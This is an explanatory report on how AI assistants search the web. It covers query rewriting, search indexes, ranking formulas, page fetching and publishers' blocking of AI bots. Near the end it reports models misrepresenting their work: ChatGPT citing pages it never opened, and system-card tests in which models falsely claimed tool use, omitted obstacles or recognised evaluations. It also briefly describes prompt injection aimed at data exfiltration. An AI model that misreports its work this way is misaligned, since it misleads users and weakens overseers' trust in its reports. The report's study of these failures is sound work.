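ChatGPT turned each question about internet service into about four queries in keyword style, while Gemini wrote about three natural-language questions. The two models differed in how far they moved from the original:

| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning to the question (maximum 1) | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Queries with an added year | 23% | 2% |
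| Queries with a brand the user didn't name | 28% | 5% |

ChatGPT kept 43 percent of the question's words. The omissions may be harmless, since words like "what" and "should" have little effect on a search. The years and brands it added matter more, because they can change which pages match.

Some of the brands in ChatGPT's queries came from its memory. If the model recommended a brand for a question with search off, it included that brand in its search queries for the same question in 67 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for other brands. In the software market, where the model rarely recalled the vendors, it added brands to only 3 percent of its queries and got vendors' names from a first round of results.

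ChatGPT also searched again for internet providers it had found in a first round, so not every added brand in the 28 percent came from memory. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) avoids this problem by looking only at the first query, which GPT-5.5 writes before it has seen any results. The study built its Italian shopping questions from search terms that name no brand, so a brand in the first query probably came from the model's memory. It reports that in some contexts popular brands get an advantage at this stage.

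Both models in Chen and Koudas's replay wrote new queries each time they received the same question. The researchers measured this with Jaccard overlap, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of different items in both sets together. If two runs have four queries each and share one, there are seven different queries in all, so the overlap is 1/7, or 14 percent. ChatGPT's queries overlapped by 2.7 percent between two runs on the same day. With four queries per run, this would mean that only about one pair of runs in five shared even one query.

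The 2.7 percent figure must refer to whole queries. ChatGPT keeps 43 percent of a question's words, so two runs would share far more than 2.7 percent of their words. The figure therefore exaggerates how much the searches differ. "Heat pump cold climate test" and "cold climate heat pump test" would count as different queries, although a search engine might treat them almost alike. Still, asking the same question twice sets off different searches, which is one reason the links can change.

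### Queries that prejudge the answer

A query can rule out a good answer, most simply by omitting part of the request. If a model shortens the heat-pump request to "best cold climate heat pumps", it drops "independent" and "tests", and the results may be mostly sellers' pages and buying guides. Splitting the request into several searches can help. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) describes a request for a new mascara that led to two searches, one for the "best mascaras" and one for "what to look for". A system that ran only the first would get recommendations without the criteria for judging them.

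Added words can do similar damage. A year is useful in a search for current prices, but "2026" in the heat-pump query could favor new articles over a careful field trial from 2019. A brand name would tend to return the manufacturer's own pages, which this user wanted to avoid. Search Engine Land also reports that GPT-5.4 restricts some searches to websites it treats as trustworthy. That probably keeps out a lot of junk, but it would also exclude a small test laboratory that the model doesn't recognize.

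A query may also assume the conclusion. A search for "why heat pumps fail in cold weather" is likely to find pages that explain the failure, whether or not it is common. A model may pass on such an assumption from the user's question. Nakano and colleagues observed that WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question. They tested it on 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, each worded skeptically, neutrally and as if it were true. For example, "Do different parts of the tongue detect different tastes?" became "Which part of the tongue detects sweetness?" Questions that assumed the false belief seemed to get inaccurate answers more often, but the researchers considered the sample too small for firm conclusions. They found no clear sign that such wording made the model more likely to endorse the belief. They checked only the answers, so the queries may not have caused the inaccuracies.

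In one failed search, Search-R1 put its own guess into a query and then gave that guess as its answer. The question was who directed a film with Steve Cochran and the actor who played the sheriff in the television series *Bonanza*. The model correctly identified the second actor as Ray Teal and searched for a film with both men. The results didn't name one, so it repeated the query and got the same page. It then searched for a "film directed by Sam Peckinpah" with the two actors, although none of the printed excerpts had mentioned Peckinpah. The search engine returned a page about him, and the model answered "Sam Peckinpah" instead of the correct answer, Louis King.

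SmartSearch's novelty rule could have discouraged the repeated query, but it wouldn't have caught the guess, because the page about Peckinpah was new. The usefulness judge might have caught it, because it is given the correct answer during training, but an assistant answering a real user has no such judge.

### Personal information in queries

Queries can also contain information about the user. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT estimates a general location from the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. When someone in the San Francisco area asks for good restaurants nearby, ChatGPT may search for "top restaurants San Francisco". If memory is on, ChatGPT can also use facts saved from earlier conversations. For a user who once mentioned being vegan, the query may become "good vegan restaurants San Francisco".

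ChatGPT sometimes sends these queries to outside search providers, and it may also share the user's general location. OpenAI says it doesn't give them the user's IP address or account information to run the search. The provider therefore doesn't learn from OpenAI whose query it is, but it does receive the text, which may be revealing. Details more sensitive than "vegan", such as a diagnosis, an employer's name or facts about a legal dispute, could get into a query in the same way, especially since so many query words come from earlier in the conversation.

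Sharing a device's more exact location with ChatGPT is optional and off by default. OpenAI says it may pass a user's location to trusted companies that supply local information such as business listings and weather reports. Users who want to keep personal details out of a search can turn off memory and ask in a new conversation. ChatGPT then builds its queries from little more than the request and an approximate location.

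## Finding and ranking pages

The assistant sends each query to a search system, which may be run by the company behind the assistant, an outside search provider, or a firm that copies Google's results without permission. Even a well-worded query fails if the index lacks the right page or the system ranks that page too low to pass it to the model.

### Whose index each assistant uses

The most detailed public record comes from the US government's antitrust case against Google over search. On September 2, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) issued an opinion on what Google had to change after losing the case. The opinion summarizes testimony from several AI companies about how their products search. A Microsoft witness, for example, testified that chatbots treat search results as fact, so poor results lead directly to poor answers. The table combines this record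 with companies' statements and outsiders' inferences.

| Assistant | Source of its results | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews, AI Mode | Google's own index | Google's guide for site owners |
| Gemini app | Google's own index, through a system called FastSearch | Testimony by Google |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's own index and sometimes other providers | OpenAI's help page and testimony |
| ChatGPT | Possibly Google's results, through a scraper | Outside inference |
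| Perplexity | Possibly Google's results, through a scraper | Press reports and a lawsuit |
| Claude | Possibly Google's index, through a cloud service | A Google slide shown at the trial |

OpenAI states that it uses outside search providers and also has its own crawler, OAI-Searchbot, which a website must allow to be eligible for ChatGPT's results. According to the testimony, OpenAI built its own index because it had problems with the quality of outside providers' results. It had also asked Google for a partnership, but Google declined. None of this shows how many of ChatGPT's searches go to OpenAI's index and how many go to a provider.

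Some outsiders think ChatGPT uses Google's results anyway. Marie Haynes, a search consultant, writes that recent tests suggest it does, and that OpenAI once appeared on a list of customers of SerpApi, a company that scrapes Google's results. But the list doesn't show what OpenAI did with the results. It may have used them to evaluate its own index.

A Perplexity executive testified that the company runs a search, picks out high-quality sources, retrieves snippets from them and ranks the snippets before a language model writes the answer. This description doesn't identify whose index Perplexity uses. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) names Perplexity among SerpApi's customers. Microsoft uses Bing for some searches in its Copilot assistant, and Google provides Meta with a search API for Meta's models.

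The only evidence on Claude is a Google slide that a government lawyer showed the court, as MLex reported. The slide was about Vertex AI, the Google Cloud service that lets other companies ground their models in Google Search. According to the slide, Anthropic would "continue to only have access to what Vertex has access to", if not less. "Continue" suggests that Anthropic already had some access in 2025, but not that Claude's search feature used it. The opinion describes Grok and DeepSeek without naming a search provider for either.

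### Lawsuits over scraped results

SerpApi sends Google automated searches disguised as those of ordinary users, then sells the results. Google sued it on December 19, 2025. In *Why we’re taking legal action against SerpApi’s unlawful scraping*, Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), accused the company of bypassing security measures that protect other people's copyrighted content in Google's results. The suit relies on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that prohibits breaking technical locks on copyrighted works.

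Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers has dismissed Google's complaint twice. In her first ruling, on July 20, 2026, she found that Google's anti-bot system doesn't protect copyrighted work in the way the DMCA requires, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026). She permanently rejected the claim over ordinary search results but let Google revise other claims. *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google then dropped its arguments about Shopping and Maps and concentrated on content it licenses from others.

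The judge dismissed this narrower version on November 9 and gave Google until November 30 to try again. If Google missed the deadline, it would lose the right to bring the same claims later. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, points out that the judge ruled only that Google hadn't alleged enough facts to support a claim under the DMCA, not that scraping is lawful.

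Reddit brought a similar case in the fall of 2025 against SerpApi, Perplexity and others, over Reddit posts that SerpApi had scraped from Google's results. Masnick (2026), a critic of both suits, objects in *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped* that Reddit's users hold the copyright in their posts and that SerpApi scraped Google, not Reddit.

Schwartz adds that Google seems to be stopping many scrapers without going to court. An assistant that depends on scraped results could suddenly lose them, even if its supplier wins its case.

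### Matching words

Search systems commonly match words, compare meanings, merge several lists and then rerank the best candidates with a second model. OpenAI says only that ChatGPT ranks results by "multiple factors", and the products' exact formulas are unpublished. The formulas below are standard in search research, but the products may use variants or something else.

The classic method for matching words is BM25. It gives each page a score for every word in the query and adds the scores up:

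score = sum over the query's words of IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs on the page, L is the length of the page and A is the average length of pages in the index. The constants k and b are often about 1.2 and 0.75. IDF, or inverse document frequency, makes rare words count for more:

IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

N is the number of pages in the index, and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose an index has a million pages, of which 100,000 contain "heat" and 1,000 contain "COP" (coefficient of performance). The IDF is 2.30 for "heat" and 6.91 for "COP", so a match on "COP" counts three times as much.

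The rest of the formula limits the benefit of repeating a word. On a page of average length, one mention multiplies the IDF by 1, five mentions by 1.77 and twenty mentions by 2.08. The multiplier can never reach 2.2, so a seller gains little from writing "heat pump" a hundred times. The formula also corrects for page length, because long pages contain more words of every kind. On a page twice the average length, one mention multiplies the IDF by 0.71 instead of 1.

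BM25 is fast and works well for exact terms such as a model number, but it doesn't account for meaning. A laboratory report on "air-source units at low ambient temperature" scores zero for the query "heat pump cold weather", although it may be exactly what the user wants. If the user searches for a heat pump's "COP" (coefficient of performance), a page about a police officer scores for containing the word "cop".

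### Matching meaning

Embeddings address this problem. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a vector, a list of usually hundreds of numbers, and its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The search system computes the vectors of its pages in advance. When a query arrives, it computes one more vector and looks for the pages closest to it, usually by cosine similarity:

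cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …) / (length of q × length of p)

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

In a made-up example with two-number vectors, the heat-pump query is (3, 4), the report on air-source units is (4, 3) and the page about the police officer is (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5, so the report scores (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96 and the police page scores (3 × 4 − 4 × 3) / 25 = 0. The report scores much higher even though it shares no important word with the query.

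Embeddings can blur details, which is the opposite of BM25's weakness. Descriptions of a test at −5 °C and a test at −20 °C may get nearly the same vector because their topics are so similar, but only one answers the request. Many search systems therefore use both methods.

Chen and Koudas examined whether ChatGPT's ranking more closely resembles ranking by meaning or by keywords. In their API replay, a page's rank correlated at 0.20 with its best embedding similarity to the model's queries, and at 0.08 with its best BM25 score. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders matched perfectly. When they considered both measures together, embedding similarity still had the larger effect. They conclude that ChatGPT ranks pages by meaning, even though its queries look like lists of keywords.

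A correlation of 0.20 is weak, though, and the researchers say that text matching explains little of the order. One reason may be that they could only compare pages already on ChatGPT's list. If matching mainly determines which pages get onto the list, it will look less important when only those pages are compared. The embedding model they describe is also small and public, and OpenAI's model may represent the same pages differently.

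Signals other than a page's text probably affect its ranking too. Websites that the model had recommended with search turned off ranked 1.38 times higher in ChatGPT's lists. The model's own queries may explain this, without the search system favoring those websites. The model often includes brands it learned in training, and a query with a company's name brings up that company's website.

### Merging lists and reranking

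An assistant that sends several queries gets several lists and has to combine them. In the replay, ChatGPT got back a single re-ranked list for all the queries it sent in one call. A system that uses both BM25 and embeddings has to combine two lists even for one query. Adding the scores doesn't work well, because a BM25 score can be 5 or 50, while a cosine similarity is never above 1.

Reciprocal rank fusion gets around this by ignoring the scores and using only the positions:

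score = sum over the lists of 1 / (60 + rank)

A page that is missing from a list gets no points from that list. Suppose the assistant sends two queries for the heat-pump request, one for laboratory tests at −20 °C and one for field trials in occupied homes. A manufacturer's test page comes first for the laboratory query but doesn't appear for the field-trial query. A research institute's report covers both kinds of test and comes fourth in one list and fifth in the other.

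| Page | Laboratory list | Field-trial list | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's test page | 1st | Absent | 1/61 | 0.0164 |
| Institute's report | 4th | 5th | 1/64 + 1/65 | 0.0310 |

The institute's report wins by a wide margin because the constant 60, the usual choice, makes the difference between first and fifth place small compared with the difference between being on a list and being absent. Without the constant, the manufacturer's page would win by 1 to 0.45. Even a page ranked 61st on both lists would narrowly beat the manufacturer's page when the constant is 60.

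This helps when each query covers a different part of the request, as it does here. But the best field trial might never appear for the laboratory query, and would then rank below mediocre pages that appear on both lists. Also, if the assistant sends three wordings of the same question, a page that matches that question gets credit three times for one match.

After merging, a second model may rerank the best candidates. An embedding model processes the query and the page separately, and the system compares only the two vectors. A reranking model reads the query and the page's text together and returns one relevance score for the pair:

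score = R(query, page)

The system then sorts the candidates by this score. R stands for the whole model, which is trained on examples of relevant and irrelevant pages. Because the model processes the query and page together, it is more likely to distinguish a test at −20 °C from one at −5 °C. However, the system can't compute these scores in advance, and it must run the model fifty times per query to score fifty candidates. Rerankers therefore work on a short list and can't recover pages that the earlier steps missed.

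### FastSearch

Google has had to disclose more than its competitors about the ranking system behind its assistant. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Google grounds its Gemini models with FastSearch, a proprietary system that produces a short, ranked list of web results. FastSearch is faster than ordinary Google Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are lower in quality than Search's fully ranked results. The court based this finding on a Google executive's testimony and gave no figure, so the size of the difference is unknown.

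FastSearch uses a set of ranking signals called RankEmbed, and another passage of the opinion, quoted by Search Engine Journal, says it derives "primarily from the RankEmbed model". Search Engine Roundtable reported that RankEmbed is a deep-learning model that uses 70 days of search logs and scores from human quality raters. The name suggests that it compares embeddings. If so, Gemini's results depend heavily on similarity in meaning, adjusted by evidence of what searchers and raters found useful.

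Other companies can't call FastSearch directly, but they can use Vertex AI, which gives them information from the results without the ranked list. Google withholds the list to protect its intellectual property. The Gemini app also goes through Vertex, but it gets parts of other Search features that outside customers don't, such as the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. The slide that MLex reported also gives a lower rating to the web results offered to Vertex than to those offered to the Gemini app.

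A commentator quoted by Search Engine Journal guesses that FastSearch also skips many of Google's spam and quality checks and ignores links between websites. The first guess is plausible for a system that trades quality for speed. Chen and Koudas have some evidence against the second. Among pages on the same website, those with links from more outside websites got more citations, and the association was much stronger for Gemini (33.7 percent more citations per standard deviation) than for ChatGPT (3.7 percent). But they measured the links after the citations, so the links may not be the cause.

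### How far the results differ from public search

If assistants used ordinary search results, the pages they retrieve should also appear when a person types the same query into Google or Bing. Chen and Koudas tested this with the queries the models had written, and collected the public results from a US location within a day or two.

They found almost no overlap. Of the pages that ChatGPT's model retrieved, 97 percent were outside Google's top 50 for all the queries behind the answer, and 99 percent were outside Bing's top 30. Only 0.7 percent were in Google's top 10. In the smaller market of software for architecture and construction firms, 99 percent were outside Google's top 50. These figures make it unlikely that this model's search simply passed on scraped Google results. The ChatGPT app may use different providers from the API, so Haynes could still be right about the app.

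The websites overlapped far more than the pages. Of the pages ChatGPT retrieved, 51 percent came from websites that appeared in Google's top 50. This may be partly due to the subject of the questions. A company that sells home internet service has many similar pages for its plans, prices and support, so two search systems can return the same company's website but different pages from it. Results might well overlap more for questions with one obvious page, such as a Wikipedia article.

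The result for Gemini is harder to explain. Its API searches Google, yet 93 percent of the pages Gemini cited were outside Google's top 50 for Gemini's own queries, and only 5.6 percent were in the top 10. The researchers rule out differences in time and place as the explanation. A useful check would be to collect Google's public results twice, a day apart, and compare them.

Xu and colleagues made a similar comparison for AI Overviews, but with domains instead of pages. They took the cited domains and the ordinary results from the same screen, so both sets came from the same moment and place. On average, 31.5 percent of the cited domains were among the first five results, 48.0 percent were among the first ten and 70.2 percent were somewhere on the first page. This is a generous test, since a different page from the same domain counts as a match and the first page had about 32 links on average,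 many to videos and social media.

Google tells site owners that its AI features "are rooted in our core Search ranking and quality systems". Xu and colleagues conclude that Google selects sources for Overviews using a mechanism distinct from its ranking algorithm. Both claims could be true, depending on how Google processes a query before it produces the Overview.

Query fan-out is the simplest explanation. A page that ranks first for one of the related queries may not appear at all for the original. For the question about a weedy lawn, a page on weed prevention could come from the ordinary ranking for "how to prevent weeds in lawn". Xu and colleagues could compare Overviews only with the results for the original query, so they can't tell whether the pages come from fan-out or from a separate ranking system. Someone with access to the fan-out queries could find out by searching for each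 one.

Chen and Koudas looked up Gemini's own queries, and the overlap was still very low. Fan-out therefore can't explain their result, but FastSearch might. FastSearch ranks fewer documents using a narrower set of signals, so its order could differ greatly from the order on the public results page. Google could still describe such a system as "rooted in" its core ranking, because the system searches the same index with signals from Google Search. However, the court's finding concerns Gemini models in general and doesn't establish that AI Overviews use FastSearch in the same way.

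A page's position on Google is a poor guide to whether ChatGPT or Gemini will find it. Someone who repeats an assistant's query on Google may also not find the pages the assistant read.

### How many results, and from which websites

Amani and colleagues counted the search results in conversations that users donated. The number of results per prompt depends on the search system and on how many queries the model sends.

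| Platform | Results per query | Results per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 14.06 | 43.24 |
| Claude | 9.19 | 16.61 |
| Grok | 8.95 | 40.68 |
| DeepSeek | 5.46 | 14.37 |

Claude and Grok get about the same number of results per query, but Grok gets more than twice as many per prompt because it sends more queries. A longer list gives the model more to choose from, though it may also contain more irrelevant pages. In Chen and Koudas's replay, the small ChatGPT model got 26 pages per question, well below the 43 in Amani and colleagues' study. The two studies used different models and questions, and Amani and colleagues may have counted a page more than once if several queries returned it.

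A few websites supply a large share of these results. In the donated conversations, the ten most frequent domains accounted for 21.3 percent of ChatGPT's results and 32.3 percent of Grok's. In the API test, Grok's share was similar at 29 percent, but ChatGPT's was much higher at 47.8 percent. ChatGPT's API figure is less reliable, because GPT-5.3-chat searched for only 140 of the 1,000 prompts and got fewer than 5,000 results, compared with 1.2 million in the conversations.

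The most prominent websites also differ by platform. Reddit and YouTube lead the results on ChatGPT and Grok and rank high on DeepSeek, but Amani and colleagues found neither in Claude's results. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping platform, is prominent on DeepSeek and absent from the other three. Each platform's users had their own conversations, so differences in what people ask could explain some of this, but they are unlikely to explain why two of the world's most popular websites are missing from Claude's results.

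Access is a more likely reason in Reddit's case. Reddit has a deal with Google for its data, and its lawsuit shows that it objects to companies getting its posts in other ways. A search provider without such a deal may leave Reddit out. Anthropic or its provider could also exclude both sites on purpose. Either way, Claude probably didn't receive Google's ordinary results unfiltered, because Reddit and YouTube are common in them.

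Users who want first-hand accounts would notice the difference most. Someone who asks how owners like their heat pumps in winter might get forum threads and videos from ChatGPT, and news articles and company pages from Claude. The absence of Reddit would matter less for the request for independent tests, and might leave more room for laboratory reports.

The links in AI Overviews are less concentrated on a few websites than the results beneath them. Xu and colleagues found that the ten most frequent hosts accounted for 29.7 percent of the links in Overviews and 54.5 percent of those on the first page of results. The first pages had about twice as many different hosts as the Overviews, but also about four times as many links. YouTube was the most frequent host in Overviews, with 5.5 percent of the links, followed by English Wikipedia, Facebook, Instagram and USA Today. More than half of the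 hosts appeared in an Overview only once in 40 days. The Overview percentages cover only cited pages, while the chatbot percentages cover everything their searches returned, so the two aren't directly comparable.

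## Opening pages and selecting the text the model reads

A search gives the model a list of addresses, usually with a title and some text for each. The model can write its answer from this material or open some of the pages first. The links in the answer look the same in both cases.

### Snippets, passages and full text

Suppose the search for heat-pump tests finds a 60-page report from a technical institute. The report and the details in the table are invented.

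| What the model receives | What it learns | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Title and snippet | A heat pump had a COP (coefficient of performance) of 2.1 at −20 °C | Which heat pump it was and who tested it |
| Extracted passages | The table of results and the test conditions | A note elsewhere that the figures leave out the energy used for defrosting |
| Full text | All of this, plus a statement on page 58 that the manufacturer paid for the tests | Possibly page 58 anyway, since a model can overlook a sentence in a long text |

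The user asked for independent tests, so whether the report belongs on the list depends on page 58. A model that read only the snippet could still include the report, quote the right figure and give a working link, and the user would have no reason to suspect that it hadn't read page 58. The short excerpts attached to Claude's citations don't help much, because they don't show how much the model read.

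### OpenAI's three actions

OpenAI's developer guide describes three actions a model can take on the web. "Search" sends a query, "open_page" opens a page, and "find_in_page" looks for something within a page. Only reasoning models can use the last two, so other models must work from what the search returned. The API records each action, so a developer can check whether the model opened a page before citing it.

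Developers can also request a list of sources, which is often longer than the list of citations. OpenAI describes it as the complete list of addresses the model "consulted", but the model may not have opened them. In a small test described in *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw*, GPT-4o returned 12 sources per search, even though it isn't a reasoning model and can't open pages.

Searching for text within a 60-page report saves a lot of reading. But if the search works by matching words, looking for "funded by" would miss "with financial support from", as it would in any keyword search.

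OpenAI also limits how much text the model gets. Developers can set the amount of context from search results to low, medium or high, but this doesn't fix the number of sources. GPT-4o got 12 sources at both the low and high settings, so any difference must have been in the amount of text per source. A separate cap limits the text that searches return during a run, and developers can lift it for long research tasks. The context window for web search holds 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), even if the model could take in more.

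### Anthropic's search and fetch tools

Developers can give Claude the search tool without the tool for opening pages. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the page-opening tool retrieves the full text of a web page or PDF. Claude uses it when the user gives an address or names a particular document, but not for open-ended questions that don't refer to a specific page.

The heat-pump request doesn't name a page and asks for links, not an analysis, so Claude might return promising search results without opening any of them. Anthropic's example of using both tools is a request to find recent articles on quantum computing and analyze the most relevant one in detail. Adding "open each report and check who paid for the tests" to the heat-pump request would similarly give Claude a reason to open the pages.

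Claude can open only web addresses that are already in the conversation, either supplied by the user or found in an earlier search result or page. This rule is meant to stop instructions hidden in a page from getting Claude to send private information to an attacker by putting it in a web address and opening that address. It also means that Claude can't test an address it remembers from training by opening it.

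Anthropic estimates that the full text of an average web page takes up about 2,500 tokens, a large page of documentation 25,000, and a research paper in PDF form 125,000. Token counts differ somewhat between companies, but one such paper would nearly fill OpenAI's search window. To compare six long reports, an assistant therefore has to leave out most of their text or read them in turn.

### Filtering text before reading it

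In February 2026, Anthropic introduced dynamic filtering, in which Claude writes a short program to extract what seems relevant from search results or fetched pages. Only the program's output enters the context window. For the heat-pump reports, the program might keep every paragraph that contains "−20" or "COP".

Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) compares two models with and without the filter on two benchmarks. Each BrowseComp question has one answer that is deliberately hard to find. DeepsearchQA questions have many correct answers, and a model's F1 score falls if it gives wrong answers or misses right ones.

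| Model and benchmark | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, BrowseComp | 33.3% | 46.6% |
| Opus 4.6, BrowseComp | 45.3% | 61.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6, DeepsearchQA | 52.6% | 59.4% |
| Opus 4.6, DeepsearchQA | 69.8% | 77.3% |

Anthropic summarizes this as an average improvement of 11 percent with 24 percent fewer input tokens. The 11 percent must mean percentage points, since the four gains average 11.0 points. Relative to the starting scores, the average gain is about 25 percent. Filtering lowered the total cost of the tokens used for Sonnet but raised it for Opus, because the model also has to write the filtering code.

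The gains are large, and they fit Anthropic's explanation that irrelevant text makes answers worse. But the model has to decide what to keep before it has read the text properly. A filter for "−20" and "COP" would find the result the user wants but discard page 58, which contains neither term. It could also separate a figure from the footnote that qualifies it. Both benchmarks score final answers, so losing a qualification affects the score only if it changes the answer. This is especially unlikely on BrowseComp, where the answer is a single obscure fact that seldom needs a footnote.

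The alternative, cutting off a long report after a fixed number of tokens, would also drop page 58, whether or not it was relevant. A filter can at least look for words such as "funded", "sponsor" and "limitations", if the model includes them.

### Websites that refuse AI fetchers

Assistants can't open some pages. A website can list the bots it doesn't want in a file called robots.txt, which works only if the bots obey it. AI companies use separate bots for collecting training data, building a search index and opening pages for users. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, checked the robots.txt files of about 500 news publishers. The table shows the share that block each bot from their whole site, according to IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*.

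| Company | Training | Search index | Opening pages for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 38.1% (GPTBot) | 20.0% (OAI-SearchBot) | 24.8% (ChatGPT-User) |
| Anthropic | 37.5% (ClaudeBot) | 19.3% (Claude-SearchBot) | 18.3% (Claude-User) |

Publishers object most to training, but about a fifth also block the bots that search or open pages. At least 4.8 percent block ChatGPT-User, which opens pages, but not OAI-SearchBot, which collects pages for ChatGPT's search index. The index may then include an article that ChatGPT isn't supposed to open, so the model has only the text the index stored. Only 1.2 percent of publishers block Microsoft's bingbot, so the same can happen when an assistant gets its results from an ordinary search engine.

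Of the publishers, 50.9 percent block no AI bots, while 24.2 percent block more than 20. The biggest English-language sites are more restrictive. BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* covers about a hundred leading news sites in the United States and Britain and found that 71 percent block at least one bot used for retrieval or live search, according to Search Engine Journal. That measure is broader than IPTC's figures for individual bots because it counts sites that block any one of several bots. The trade publication Press Gazette reports that 34 percent of the 50 biggest publishers in the study block all 11 of the bots examined, including the BBC, the Associated Press and *The New York Times*. Another 14 percent allow all 11, including Fox News, *The Independent* and Politico.

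An assistant that obeys robots.txt files therefore reads a slanted selection of the news that leaves out some of the largest reporting organizations. Licensing deals may restore access for some assistants, but the files don't record those deals.

Blocking is also common outside news. Nearly 40 percent of the world's top sites are closed to AI crawlers that follow the rules, according to a survey by Zyte, which sells web-scraping services (Andrews, *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*). In Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), the share for newspapers is 64 percent. Some newspapers also have barriers that don't depend on a bot's cooperation. For example, 21 percent use CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from machines.

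Publishers can't always allow one use of their pages while refusing another. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, attributes over 36 percent of crawler activity to bots that combine search, training and work for AI agents. It has proposed a signal that lets publishers set separate permissions for search, AI answers and training. According to IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal*, only 21 of 502 publishers use it. One is the Norwegian newspaper Dagbladet, which allows search and refuses the other two uses. To keep their text out of Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, publishers can use an older instruction, "nosnippet", but this also removes the snippet from ordinary search results.

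### Pages that open with the wrong text

A refusal produces an error, but other failures return text that looks like a successful result, so the model has to detect that something is missing.

Many websites send a nearly empty page and build the rest with a program that runs in the reader's browser. In Zyte's survey, 36 percent of newspaper sites rely on such programs. Anthropic's fetch tool doesn't run them. *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* describes a programming tutorial for which the tool returned a title, a notice and a placeholder for a menu, but none of the examples in Python, Java and other languages. Claude correctly identified why they were missing.

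Developers can cap the length of a fetched page, and the tool cuts off anything beyond the cap. With a cap of 5,000 tokens, the tutorial page ended in the middle of a web address in its navigation links, before the tutorial itself began. A higher cap would help, but long reports often put their limitations and funding near the end, where a cut can still remove them. Paywalls can have a similar effect if a newspaper shows non-subscribers only the first paragraphs of an article. The model might then read a manufacturer's claim but miss the criticism further down.

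The text may also be old. Anthropic's fetch tool stores copies of pages to save time, and Anthropic warns in the guide that a copy may not match the current version. Anthropic says later versions of the tool let developers bypass the stored copy. OpenAI lets developers restrict the model to stored or indexed pages. An old copy matters little for a report on a finished field trial, but it could lead the assistant to give last winter's price for a heat pump and link to a page that shows this winter's.

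### What to tell the user about an unread page

When an assistant can't open a page, it should look for another copy. If that fails, it should tell the user that it couldn't read the page and say what it is relying on instead, such as a snippet. It can still include the link, since the user may be able to open it. For the heat-pump list, "I couldn't open this report, so I haven't checked who paid for it" would be more useful than leaving the report out or presenting it as checked.

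The assistant should also avoid guessing why a page couldn't be fetched, because Anthropic's fetch tool returns the same error code for any HTTP error, including dead addresses, refusals and server faults. Anthropic's search tool returns an empty list when nothing matches and an error when the search itself breaks. An assistant that treated the two alike could tell the user that no independent tests exist when its search for them had failed.

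In *An Epistemic Failure*, Tow (2026) describes asking ChatGPT to examine documents on his own website and suggest questions for visitors. ChatGPT replied that the pages couldn't be reached and proposed explanations such as blocked crawlers and server restrictions. It then gave advice about the documents anyway and cited them. Tow could open the pages himself and concluded that ChatGPT had mistaken its own failure for a fact about his site. He may be right, but a site can work in a browser and still refuse a bot, so ChatGPT's explanation could also have been correct. Either way, it had no basis for citing documents it hadn't opened. This is one user's account and can't show how often this happens.

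OpenAI tests a more extreme version of the problem by making the search tool unavailable and giving models a task that would normally require a search. A model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge that the tool was unavailable. According to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a report on the model's safety tests, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort. A related test uses coding tasks chosen to tempt models into false reports, including claims that they had used a tool or verified something. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra on that test.

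Progress since then has been uneven. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. On most other alignment tests, they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. The system card's summary, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), also describes both models as more likely to omit known obstacles. OpenAI found that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

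These tests apply only partly to web search. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without the standard instructions its products use to try to prevent such deception, so ChatGPT may deceive less often. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing evaluations, and a model that suspects it is being tested may report obstacles more carefully than usual.

OpenAI's test also differs from ordinary search because a missing search tool affects the whole task and is hard to overlook. In an ordinary search, nine pages may open and a tenth fail, but the model still has a snippet from the tenth and enough material to write a fluent answer. When a tool cuts a page off, there may be no error message. Omissions could therefore be more common in search than in OpenAI's test, even if the model has no tendency to deceive.

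A more direct test would make one important page fail to open and check whether the answer mentions it. Researchers should use the API's record of opened pages instead of asking the model what it read. For this reason, *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw* tests the model's account of its sources separately from what the API returned.

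## Choosing which pages to cite and attaching the links

After a search, a model may have text from dozens of pages in its context window, but its answer usually links to only a few. The model has to choose which pages to cite, and the software has to attach each link to the right part of the answer.

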